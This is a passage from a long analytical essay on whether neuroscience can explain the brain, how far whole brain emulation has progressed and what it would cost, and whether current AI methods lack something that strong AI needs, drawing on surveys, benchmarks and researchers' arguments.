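| Reducing all the activity to six components | Components that matched the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory | Neither says much about how the chip processes information |

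Even with all of these results, nobody could have written the student's explanation. The results resemble brain data, so rhythms or tuned cells in a brain may reveal just as little about what the brain is doing.

*The Giant Hippocampus* concludes that the experiment had plenty of data but lacked a theory of which structures do which jobs. Jonas and Kording largely agree. They write that they could have looked for adders if they had known that processors contain them. They also think better experiments would have helped, such as making the chip repeat one operation while they disabled its parts.

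### Is a chip a fair stand-in for a brain?

A processor is a general-purpose machine, and everything particular to *Donkey Kong* is in the game's program, outside the chip, so it is hardly surprising that Jonas and Kording could not find the game in the transistors. A brain has no separate program, and much of its tissue is specialised, so damaging it can reveal more than damaging a chip can. Broca, for example, found a region that matters for speech. Jonas and Kording accept that a mammal's brain is much more specialised than their chip in many ways.

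They also disabled single transistors, whereas a stroke destroys a whole area. Disabling a larger part, such as the separate graphics chip, might have shown roughly what it was for. They concede this but reply that knowing where something happens is only the first step towards knowing how. Broca's discovery, likewise, has not yet led to an explanation of grammar.

A third complaint is that neuroscientists developed these methods for brains, which are noisy, change with experience and can often work around damage. Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too freely from chips to brains. But several of the differences should have made the chip easier to understand. It has one type of transistor, while a brain has hundreds of types of neuron, and it always does the same thing in the same situation.

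The experiment shows that common methods can produce convincing but misleading results even with perfect data. It doesn't show that most results about brains are misleading, because neuroscientists combine these methods with theories and experiments designed to test them.

### Where theory and experiment have worked

Some parts of neuroscience are well established. In the early 1950s Alan Hodgkin, Andrew Huxley and Bernard Katz measured the electrical currents in a giant nerve fibre from a squid. Hodgkin and Huxley then calculated the shape of a spike from the flow of sodium and potassium through the cell's membrane. Albright and colleagues say this work did for the study of neurons what the structure of DNA did for the rest of biology.

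The early stages of vision are among the best-understood parts of the brain. Researchers can trace signals from the eye to the cortex and explain why many cells there respond to edges, a response Hubel and Wiesel discovered. But in 2005 Bruno Olshausen and David Field estimated that researchers still could not explain about 85% of what the first visual area of the cortex does. Researchers had mostly tested cells with simple patterns such as bars, which are easier to analyse than scenes such as a street or a forest.

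Research on the brain's map of space is another success. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported cells in a rat's hippocampus that fire when the rat is in a particular place. In 2005 a team led by May-Britt and Edvard Moser described cells in a neighbouring region that each fire at many places, arranged in a regular triangular pattern across the floor. Networks of such cells could track a rat's position as it walks, much as the fly's ring tracks its heading. How a rat uses the map to choose a route is less clear, and some of these cells also respond to other things, such as the pitch of a sound.

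Theorists proposed the ring of direction cells in the 1990s to explain recordings from rats, about twenty years before researchers saw an actual ring at work in a fly. The later researchers knew what to look for because they had the kind of theory that Jonas and Kording did without. No theory of language or reasoning is as precise, and nobody knows whether the same approach will work there.

### Do accurate models count as explanations?

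Many neuroscientists now use artificial neural networks as models of the brain. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that networks that were better at recognising objects also better predicted how cells in a monkey's visual cortex respond to pictures. The mouse project of 2025 included a network that predicted how cells would respond to new videos and new kinds of image. Other researchers have used language models to predict brain activity in people reading or listening.

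These models meet some of Marr's requirements. An object-recognition network solves the problem that the visual cortex is thought to solve, and its layers suggest how the cortex might do it. Researchers have also used such a network to design images that made cells in a monkey's brain fire more strongly than ordinary pictures did, which they could not have done with a model that only summarised old data.

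But accuracy doesn't prove that a model works as the brain does, since quite different networks can predict the same recordings about equally well. In 2024, Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues showed that simple features, such as a sentence's length and position in a passage, accounted for much of the apparent success of language models on some widely used datasets. At the conference Nautilus describes, the neuroscientist Arash Afraz suggested that artificial neurons resemble real ones about as much as stick figures resemble people. The models may still be useful, since a good model always leaves things out, but Andrew Saxe of Oxford told the magazine that nobody knows which details matter.

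The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta (2018) argues that models that predict the brain better give scientists less understanding of it. In the visual cortex, for example, the older models of edge-detecting cells fit in a few lines of mathematics but predict responses to natural scenes poorly. Large networks predict these responses better, but they are too complex for anyone to understand as a whole. She adds in a podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 186 Mazviita Chirimuuta*, that scientists describe perception as computation partly because this makes it simpler to study, which doesn't prove that the brain itself computes.

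The trade-off may not be permanent, because researchers can switch off any unit in an artificial network and repeat an experiment a million times, which is impossible with a living brain. So far, though, they have traced only some of the steps inside large networks. If accurate prediction counts as explanation, neuroscientists might explain much of the brain well before the end of Wiesel's century. But much of the work would remain, even with a perfect model, if people must also be able to follow the explanation.

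## How long might it take to copy a human brain in a computer?

A whole brain emulation would be strong AI even if its builders could not explain how it thinks, since it could do whatever intellectual work the original brain could. In a 2024 survey, the median neuroscientist gave an even chance that somebody would copy a human brain by 2125. Some people working on the problem think it could happen in the late 2040s.

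*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to give the same outputs as the original, while an emulation has to give them for the same internal reasons. The report's example is a language model trained on a woman's diary. It could imitate her style and opinions, but if a friend asked it about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation of her brain would recall the memory or report that she had none.

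### Mapping, measuring and running

To emulate a brain, researchers have to map its structure, measure how its parts behave and run a model of the whole. For the map, they preserve a brain after death, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software traces each nerve fibre from one slice to the next, and people correct its mistakes. To measure behaviour, researchers record living neurons, often by engineering them to glow when active. They can also switch cells on with light and watch how others respond. Finally, programmers build a network with the same connections, adjust it until its activity matches the recordings, and give it a virtual body.

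The table shows how far researchers have got towards copying the brains of five animals. It draws on the report by Zanichelli and colleagues and on *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* by Schons, the report's project leader. The information on the mouse model comes from SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic*.

| Animal | Neurons | Map | Share of neurons recorded at once | A leading model |
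|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About ten complete maps | 50% | A worm that zigzags towards a chemical |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain photographed, tracing unfinished | 70–80% | A visual circuit that steers a swimming robot |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete for one female and one male | 1% | Most of the brain, tested on feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³ out of about 500 | 1–2% | A cortex of nearly ten million neurons |
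| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³ out of about 1.2 million | Close to 0% | 86 billion simplified neurons with estimated wiring |

Researchers have a complete map of the fly's brain but few recordings of its single cells. They have good recordings from the zebrafish but no finished map. They may soon have both for one zebrafish larva, because a team recorded about 70,000 of its neurons for two hours and then began to map the same brain.

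Running a model is the most advanced of these tasks. Jianfeng Feng and his colleagues at Fudan University in China have run a network of 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,012 graphics chips. It took ten hours to reproduce five minutes of brain activity, 120 times slower than a brain. Each model neuron had about 600 connections, while Schons's best guess for a real one is 2,000. The team estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of Feng's head, and MRI cannot show single neurons. So computers can nearly run a network the size of a human brain, but this one is not a copy of anybody's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues think memory and the speed of communication between chips now limit such models more than calculation speed does.

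### What the worm's map leaves out

In 1986 John White and colleagues published a map of the nervous system of *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. The map showed about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 direct electrical connections. They had traced the cells by hand with coloured pens on printed photographs, and the project took 15 years. Forty years later, nobody has built an emulation of the worm that researchers generally accept.

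The map shows which cells touch and in how many places, but not how strongly one cell affects another or how that changes when the worm learns. It also leaves out signals that travel outside the synapses, such as those carried by the worm's more than 300 neuropeptides, small molecules that can spread to distant cells. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues switched on single neurons with light and measured the responses, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head. Signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict, because cells were also communicating outside the synapses. Up to half of the synaptic connections can also differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

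OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, built a digital worm whose nervous system moves its body, but the body sent no sensory signals back. BAAIWorm, which a Chinese team introduced in 2024, includes this feedback, and its digital worm can zigzag towards a simulated chemical. But it has only 136 of the worm's 300 neurons, and its builders checked five of those against electrical recordings. They adjusted the connections until the network's activity resembled that of a real worm. Many different connection settings might produce a similar match, so the model could move correctly even if its connections differ from a real worm's. None of the worm models that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed includes neuropeptides.

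Quilee Simeon and colleagues tried to avoid the biology by training neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. Their best networks could predict a worm's brain activity for about 20 steps of 0.7 seconds. With one type of network, doubling the data cut the error by a factor of 1.57. If predicting 180 steps, nine times as many, requires an error nine times smaller, the number of doublings is

log(9) / log(1.57) ≈ 4.9,

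which means about 30 times as much data, or recordings from more than 8,000 worms. That would buy two minutes of prediction, with no account of what the worm senses or does.

Critics of brain emulation argue that if scientists can't copy a worm's brain forty years after mapping it, they have no hope of copying anything bigger. Schons replies that hardly anyone has tried. OpenWorm lists about 125 contributors, and he and his colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Researchers also couldn't switch worm neurons on with light until 2005. He is probably right that more effort would have produced a better simulation of the worm. But researchers already had the map, so a large part of the problem was that they lacked measurements of how the cells behave.

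### Why the fly has gone better

The fruit fly's first complete brain map appeared in 2024, and a working model followed almost at once. Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in a Russian science newspaper, explains how Philip Shiu and colleagues at Berkeley built it. Each model neuron follows a simple rule of this kind:

τ × (rate of change of V) = −(V − V₀) + input.

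Each model neuron's voltage V drifts back to a resting level V₀ unless other cells push it up, and the time constant τ sets how fast. If V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V resets. The strength of each connection is based on the number of synapses in the map. Another program predicted from photographs which chemical each synapse uses. The thresholds and time constants are the same for every neuron because nobody can measure them individually.

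When Shiu's team switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through several layers of cells to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, the tube it eats with. The model also predicted which cells in between would matter, and some of these predictions were correct when the team tested them in living flies.

This was a better result than anyone had got from the worm's map, although the fly has over 400 times as many neurons. One possible reason is that flies, like people, rely mainly on neurons that fire spikes, while many worm neurons use gradual changes in voltage. If so, the worm makes mammal brains look harder to copy than they are. However, feeding is an instinct shared by every healthy fly, so we can learn little from the model about whether a map can recover something that one particular fly has learned.

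In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks, cleans its head, turns towards a smell and eats, and announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly. Троицкий вариант — Наука gives a more careful account, distinguishing between what follows from the measured wiring and what engineers added around it. A convincing walk is weak evidence of a faithful copy if the engineers wrote part of the walking.

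### From one cubic millimetre to a whole brain

In 2024 a team from Harvard and Google, which included Jeff Lichtman, published a map of about one cubic millimetre of human cortex. The tissue came from a patient who had surgery for epilepsy. It contained about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses, and the images took up 1,400 terabytes. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so at the same resolution it would take up

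1,400 × 1.2 million ≈ 1.7 billion terabytes.

Zanichelli and colleagues give an even higher range, 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes. Schons puts the world's total storage in 2025 at tens to hundreds of billions of terabytes. Storage is a smaller obstacle than these figures suggest, because new methods can compress such images up to 128 times, and the finished wiring diagram, without the images, would need only 1,000 to 10,000 terabytes.

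Imaging the brain would take longer to speed up. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that 20 electron microscopes running continuously would need about five years to image a mouse brain, or 100 microscope-years. A human brain is about 2,400 times as large, so it would take about 240,000 microscope-years, or 24,000 microscopes running for a decade.

Small mistakes also add up when software follows long nerve fibres. If it makes a mistake at a fraction p of the slices, the chance of following a fibre through n slices without any is

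(1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose the software makes a mistake in following a fibre at one slice in 100,000, and the slices are 30 nanometres thick. A fibre 3 millimetres long crosses 100,000 slices, so the software has a 37% chance of following it correctly. For a fibre 3 centimetres long, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. People therefore have to check the results, which can take 40 hours or more for a single complicated mouse neuron.

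This checking is the main reason maps are so expensive. The table multiplies several prices per neuron by the 86 billion neurons in a human brain.

| Price per neuron | Source of the price | Cost of a human map |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Typical for rodents now | $86 trillion |
| $100 | Zebrafish larvae in 2025 | $8.6 trillion |
| $1 | Schons's projection for a mouse | $86 billion |
| $0.10 | A price he hopes for later | $8.6 billion |

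At the lowest price per neuron, a map of the human brain would cost about as much as the Human Genome Project. Reaching that price would take a ten-thousandfold fall from the rodent price. Prices have already fallen a long way since the worm was mapped, at about $16,500 per neuron in today's money.

Schons used to find the idea of copying a human brain in a computer absurd, but in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* he explains that three advances changed his mind. Researchers can swell brain tissue to twenty times its size, so its connections are visible under ordinary light microscopes. They can also give each neuron its own combination of proteins, which works like a coloured label, so nobody has to follow the fibre slice by slice. And in 2025 Google released a tracing program that, by his calculation, makes checking about 84 times faster. He now thinks mapping a mouse brain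 could take about five years and $100 million, instead of up to 17 years and many billions, though his own guide puts the cost of the first mouse at $200–300 million.

Even at the new speed, checking a human brain would take about 18 billion hours, or nine million people working full-time for a year. The software would have to become so accurate that people hardly need to check its work.

### Can a map reveal how the parts behave?

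Faster mapping doesn't solve the worm's problem. Schons expects cell-by-cell recordings of a whole mouse brain to be decades away, and those of a whole human brain to be centuries away or impossible. Researchers can keep dead tissue under a microscope for years, but a living brain moves, scatters light and is harmed by having too many instruments put into it.

Schons hopes that a computer could learn to predict how neurons behave from how they look. Researchers would record activity in small pieces of living brain, map the same pieces afterwards, and train a program on the pairs. The program could then predict the behaviour of neurons that nobody had recorded. There is some evidence for this, since Simone Holler and colleagues found in 2021 that the size of a synapse in mouse cortex predicts its strength. But a neuron's behaviour also depends on its other parts, on chemicals around it and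 on distant cells that a small sample would miss. Schons calls the approach speculative and says it might fail entirely.

Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick and colleagues also argue that measurement is a bigger obstacle than computing power, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*. They have a different goal, a "digital twin" that stays linked to one living person and changes as the person does. They would combine detailed maps of small regions with statistics about cell types and MRI scans of the whole brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train such a model on five years of new data and reports doubts about whether it is feasible or useful. Such a twin could be valuable in medicine, but it would probably be a simulation, because it would estimate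 most of the wiring.

### The neuroscientists' dates

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also asked the 312 neuroscientists in their survey about whole brain emulation. The researchers defined an emulation as a digital brain that copies the original's internal causes so closely that its responses "would be indistinguishable from the biological version". They asked for the years by which respondents were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that somebody would have emulated at least one individual, with separate estimates for the worm, the mouse and the human.

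| Species | Median 10% year | Median 50% year | Median 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The human date is approximate because respondents had to choose the nearest year from a list that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150. An answer of "2125" therefore covers anything from about 2110 to 2137. About a quarter of those who began the survey did not finish it. The columns show how uncertain the middle respondent was, not how much respondents disagreed with one another. Still, only 10.3% of respondents saw less than a 10% chance that anyone would ever emulate a human brain.

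Other questions were about what is possible in theory. The median respondent gave a 40% chance that researchers could build an emulation with an animal's long-term memories from a detailed map of its preserved brain and recordings only from other members of its species. The median rose to 62% if researchers had also recorded the animal's own brain cells while it was alive. Schons's plan for large brains resembles the 40% case, so the median neuroscientist doubts that it would reproduce a particular individual's memories. This fits the disagreement among neuroscientists about how the brain stores memories.

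These answers are hard to reconcile with the dates. At least half of the respondents were 90% confident of a human emulation by 2200, yet at least half put the chance that one is possible, even with excellent data, at 62% or lower. Perhaps these were mostly different people, or perhaps respondents were thinking of emulation more loosely when they gave dates. The dates are better evidence that respondents generally expect a human copy in about a century than that they calculated the timing carefully.

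### Older promises and shorter estimates

In their 2008 roadmap, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom suggested that emulating a human brain should be possible before the middle of this century, if models of the neurons' electrical activity are detailed enough. They expected emulations of small mammals' brains one or two decades earlier. They thought the most likely obstacles were computing power and the cost of large scanning facilities. Both have improved a great deal since then, and Zanichelli and colleagues now regard the lack of data on how neurons behave as the more fundamental limit.

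Henry Markram made a much bolder promise in 2009, when he told a TED audience that a model human brain was possible within ten years. He led the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, which began in 2005 with the aim of simulating a rodent brain. In 2013 the European Union launched the Human Brain Project, with Markram among its leaders and a planned budget of about €1 billion over a decade. The following year, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its aims and management, and its leadership soon changed. The project ended in 2023, having produced brain atlases, software and shared computing services, but no simulated human brain. Blue Brain's models of rat brains reached 4.2 million neurons, less than a tenth of the animal's total, and its researchers had to estimate how the cells connect because nobody had mapped the connections.

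Recent estimates from people in the field are more cautious than Markram's but much earlier than 2125. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, which Paul Allen founded, described human emulation as "likely a few decades away" and said that complete zebrafish and fly emulations could take three to eight years. Schons gives the same three to eight years for an insect-sized brain, but the two forecasts are not independent, because Anton Arkhipov, a researcher at the institute, co-wrote the 2025 report with Schons. Schons's estimate also depends on an investment of at least $100 million, a condition the institute's article leaves out.

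His budget for that money has question marks in place of two extra costs, those of finding out how connections grow and disappear and how the brain's chemical signals interact. The worm's map left out both, among other things, so his date for the fly has the least support on the problems where emulation has failed before.

Schons's optimistic estimate is a copied mouse brain in the mid-2030s and a human one in the late 2040s, assuming generous funding and no major setbacks. His cautious estimate adds 10 to 20 years for the mouse and 20 to 50 for the human, which puts the human between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. Even that range is earlier than the median neuroscientist's date. Schons knows the engineering better than most of the respondents, but he also wants to attract people and money to the field. His optimistic date for a human is close to the one Sandberg and Bostrom gave seventeen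 years earlier, so the estimate has not been pushed back much in that time.

### What 2125 means for strong AI

Copying a brain is one route to strong AI, and engineers need only one route to work. For any year t, therefore,

P(strong AI by t) ≥ P(human emulation by t).

Someone who accepts the median survey answers should give strong AI at least a 10% chance by 2075 and at least a 50% chance by 2125. The survey doesn't limit how much other methods, such as training ever larger neural networks, could raise these probabilities, so it provides no evidence against strong AI in 2035.

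The minimum applies to strong AI defined by ability alone. A first emulation that ran 120 times slower than a brain would need four months on a supercomputer to do a day's thinking. Until hardware improved, it would not meet a definition such as HLMI, which requires machines to be cheaper than human workers.

Strong AI also might not require a copy of a particular person's brain. A simulation of a generic human brain that could learn would be enough, even if it had nobody's memories, and its builders could ignore much of what makes individuals different. But they would have to get the rules of learning right, and today's brain models mostly leave those out or simplify them heavily.

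AI could bring the 2125 date forward, because much of mapping is image recognition. In 2022, processing the images of a mouse brain would have taken 1,000 graphics chips 226 years. Schons says better programs and chips have cut this to one or two years. Similar gains in checking would remove the largest cost. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues did not ask respondents how much help they expected from AI, so some may already have allowed for it. Better software would do less to speed up the physical work. Technicians would still have to prepare more than a litre of tissue and pass all of it under microscopes, and researchers studying how a brain changes over a month of learning would still have to observe a living animal for a month.

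## Do current methods lack something that strong AI needs?

Many AI researchers believe that larger versions of today's systems will not become strong AI, because strong AI requires at least one idea that nobody has had yet. If they are right, its arrival depends on a discovery that nobody can schedule.

In OpenAI's early years, Andrej Karpathy, then a researcher there, tried to train programs to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. A program that presses keys at random almost never does anything worth rewarding, so it had very little to learn from. Companies now build such programs on top of language models, which learn a great deal about the world from text before they are trained to use a mouse. In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy says the project was far too early. More effort would hardly have helped, because the project needed something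 that did not exist yet.

### LeCun, Marcus and Karpathy

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, makes the most sweeping case. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) quotes him calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. His main reason, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), is that they lack a world model, a system that predicts what an action would do:

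next state = f(current state, imagined action).

A person carrying a full cup to a crowded table can foresee that reaching over the candle would burn their sleeve, and walk round the table instead. A machine with a good f could likewise simulate many plans and pick the best. LeCun says that almost no current AI agents can predict the results of their actions. Agents that write software partly get round this by running the program, seeing what breaks and trying again, but trying again can't undo physical damage such as a burnt sleeve.

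LeCun thinks machines must learn world models from video and other sensory data. In his talks he often compares a language model with a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second, the child has taken in

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

by eye, roughly as much data as there is in the text used to train a large language model. However, much of what a child sees is repetition, and children born blind also learn to reason and plan.

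In Shaastra's *The future of AI is not LLMs*, he also objects that language models are designed to do a fixed amount of computation for each piece of output, however hard the question is. Reasoning models partly overcome this limit by writing out more steps for harder problems, which increases the total computation.

LeCun has money at stake, since his company AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion to build world models. But Demis Hassabis, who oversees language models as head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI, Fortune (2026) reports.

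Gary Marcus, a psychologist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks are unreliable outside the range of their training data. In a 1998 experiment, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. Given 1111, it output 1110. A person shown the same examples would probably guess the rule "copy what you see". The network could not learn to copy the last digit because backpropagation changes each connection in proportion to the input it carries, and the last digit had always been 0 in training.

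Current language models copy unfamiliar numbers easily, so they no longer fail in this way. Marcus argues that more data only widens the range of cases a network can handle, and that the world will keep producing cases outside that range. He wants to combine networks with symbolic methods, which apply explicit rules to any input. The disagreement is about whether training data can become so broad that hardly any useful work lies outside it. Marcus had not changed his mind by September 2026, when he disputed that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026).

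Karpathy is more optimistic than either of them. He expects that building AI agents a company would use like an employee or an intern will take about a decade. Today's agents don't remember what people tell them, use computers poorly, and struggle with anything unlike the text on the internet. He thinks these problems are difficult but solvable. When Patel asked why he had said ten years and not one or fifty, Karpathy said it was an intuition from some fifteen years of watching other people's predictions. Patel said he had no idea whether learning on the job would take five, ten or fifty years to solve.

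### A survey of the field

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a panel's report on the future of AI research. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% of respondents to the panel's survey thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. According to Teun van der Weij, 475 people took the survey, 67% of them academics and 19% company employees.

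The 76% may represent far fewer than 475 people, because respondents could skip whole topics. AAAI (2025) notes that only 31% of respondents, or about 147 people, answered the questions on AI with a physical body. The question behind the 76% was also broader than The Decoder's headline, since it covered current approaches in general and not just language models.

We can't infer from these answers when respondents expect AGI. Someone could have answered "very unlikely" and still expected a new method to produce AGI by 2032. What counts as a new approach is also unclear. One respondent might have counted the training behind reasoning models as more scaling, and another as a new idea.

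The Decoder also reports that 60% of respondents thought human-like reasoning would require at least half of the methods to be symbolic. A language model can already write and run an ordinary program, which is symbolic. We also don't know whether respondents would have counted this, so it's unclear how much the result supports Marcus.

### A claim that the task is intractable

LeCun and Marcus think current methods will fail. Van Rooij, Guest and other cognitive scientists and computer scientists go much further in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), where they claim to have proved that no method can feasibly learn human-like thinking from data. They conclude that a machine resembling a human mind is astronomically unlikely within the next few decades.

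They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who collects examples of situations and of what people do in them. She wants a program, no longer than some limit K, that behaves in a human-like way. The assumptions are generous to her. Her data contain no errors, she can use any learning method that anyone ever invents, and a suitable program is guaranteed to exist. She doesn't even have to succeed every time. Her program A only needs to do slightly better than chance:

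Pr[A(s) is human-like] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε.

Here |B| is the number of possible behaviours and |Bₛ| is the number that a person might show in situation s. If two of 100 possible behaviours are human-like, a random choice has a 2% chance of being human-like, and the program has to beat that by a small margin ε.

The proof compares her task with the Perfect-vs-Chance problem. Someone receives strings of bits, each labeled 0 or 1. Either a short program can predict every label, or no short program can do noticeably better than guessing, and they must find out which. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that this problem is intractable, meaning the amount of computation it requires becomes unmanageable as the strings get longer.

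Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could give it the strings and labels as if they were situations and behaviours. If the method produced a program that beat chance, the labels would be predictable, and if it repeatedly failed, they would not be. Her method would therefore solve an intractable problem quickly, which is impossible, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method exists.

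Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, identifies a gap in this argument in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). He explains that the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow almost any pattern, but Dr. Ingenia only needs a method that works on human behaviour, which has a great deal of structure. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, for example, and their sentences mostly follow grammar. A method that learns from this structure might fail completely on the strings, and then it would not solve the intractable problem.

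Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by replacing human behaviour in the proof with labelled photographs. Every step still holds, so the proof would also show that no program can feasibly learn to recognise the objects in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Neural networks have done this since 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

One could try to repair the proof by pointing out that people can use pen and paper to carry out procedures whose results are practically impossible to predict from examples. Guerzhoy replies that the data might include the intermediate steps, which would make such procedures easier to learn. If someone hides the steps, the task becomes artificial. Nobody could learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key, but strong AI doesn't need to do that.

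His reply seems to me to refute the proof but not its conclusion, and he does not claim to have shown that human-like AI is feasible. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, finds that many other sceptical arguments also depend on what a machine can learn from a realistic amount of data. LeCun's is one of them. A large enough network could represent a world model, so the question is whether it can learn one from text. Nobody has settled that mathematically, so the best evidence comes from companies' attempts to do it.

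### Learning from a few cases

An adult can learn a new card game in an evening, while a neural network may need millions of rounds. ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, measures a similar ability using simple video games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all the games, but at the test's release the best of the leading AI models scored 0.50%.

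Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). These scores are comparable because the foundation tested Astra with its standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with another harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing what information stays available to the model.

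By September, such systems could work out an unfamiliar game, which a critic in March might have said they could not do. But the games are small and respond at once to every move, and developers had known the format since March and could have practised on similar games. A new manager who has to learn from two failed projects gets much slower and less clear feedback. The foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI.

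### Reasoning beyond the training data

FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, bears more directly on Marcus's argument. Its problems are original, so a model can't recall the answers from the internet. When Epoch AI introduced the hardest tier, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

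The two scores come from different sets of problems, because Epoch AI found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected Tier 4 with 43 problems. The errors explain little of the rise, because even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been unsolvable, the 2025 score on the other 29 would have been only about 9%.

Marcus can reply that these problems need new combinations of known techniques, and that mathematics is unusually well suited to training because a computer can check the answers. The result still narrows the gap he describes, but we can infer much less from it about problems like diagnosing a puzzling patient, where the right answer may never become known.

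### Reliability over long tasks

In a debate with the Google researcher Adam Brown, LeCun stressed a flaw in the way language models make predictions, The Decoder reports. A model writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece depends on the ones before, so an early mistake may spoil the rest. If every step had the same chance of ruining the answer, and the model could not correct itself, long answers would almost always fail. But models can now often notice and fix their own mistakes, and Brown defended the current design.

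AI models can complete increasingly long tasks. METR tracks this with a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. For a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, tested in March 2026, METR could say only that it was at least 16 hours.

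METR can no longer measure the best models well because its tasks are too short. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, testers need plenty of tasks around that length. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR calls results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Longer tasks would also be expensive to prepare, since someone has to find out how long each takes a skilled person. The horizon may have kept growing since March, but METR's chart can't show whether it has.

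Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for an employee. Suppose a model is equally likely to fail in every hour of a task. With a horizon of h hours, its chance of completing a task of t hours is

2^(−t/h).

With h at 16, Mythos would complete a 40-hour task 18% of the time, and it would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 14 minutes or less. The formula probably overestimates its reliability a little. It predicts 80% success on tasks of about five hours, but METR measured only about three hours. Models have become much more reliable on long software tasks, but they are still far less reliable than most employers expect a professional to be.

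### Learning after deployment

A newly hired assistant who is told that one client always pays in two instalments will still know it in six months. A language model can normally use this fact only while it is in the model's context, the text it is currently working with, because the connections in its network do not change when people use it.

Patel and Karpathy discuss why the two kinds of memory are so different. Meta's Llama 3 has a version with 70 billion adjustable numbers, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. If each number takes 16 bits, the network has room for

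(70 × 10⁹ × 16) / (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.07 bits

per token of training text. For each token in its context, the same model stores about 320 kilobytes, or 35 million times as much. Karpathy therefore compares what a model learned in training to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and its context to working memory. People turn some of today's experience into lasting knowledge, and language models have no routine way to do so.

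None of the three tests measures this, because a model starts each one without having done the job before. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that managing the context better can make up for some of the weakness, at least during a game. A company can also store notes and give them to the model the next day. But a good surgeon has learned more in ten years than she could write down, and nobody has shown that notes can replace that experience.

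### Physical skill

LeCun argues that current AI cannot cope with the physical world, citing the lack of household robots and of cars that can drive themselves anywhere, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026). Most ten-year-olds, by contrast, could clear the table in a stranger's kitchen. The AAAI report's explanation is that writers leave out the everyday knowledge they assume everyone has, and that watching a video does not teach a machine how to act. However, its chapter on the subject says that researchers may already have some or even most of the building blocks, and it finds no fundamental obstacle to machines with human-level physical skills.

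Better scores on mathematics, software and video games provide almost no evidence about this gap. Robotics is behind, as 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes, but this delays strong AI only under definitions that include physical work, such as the one on Metaculus.

### What a missing discovery implies about the date

Suppose strong AI needs exactly one more idea, and the chance that someone will have it is the same every year. If m is the median wait, the chance of having it within t years is

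P(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m).

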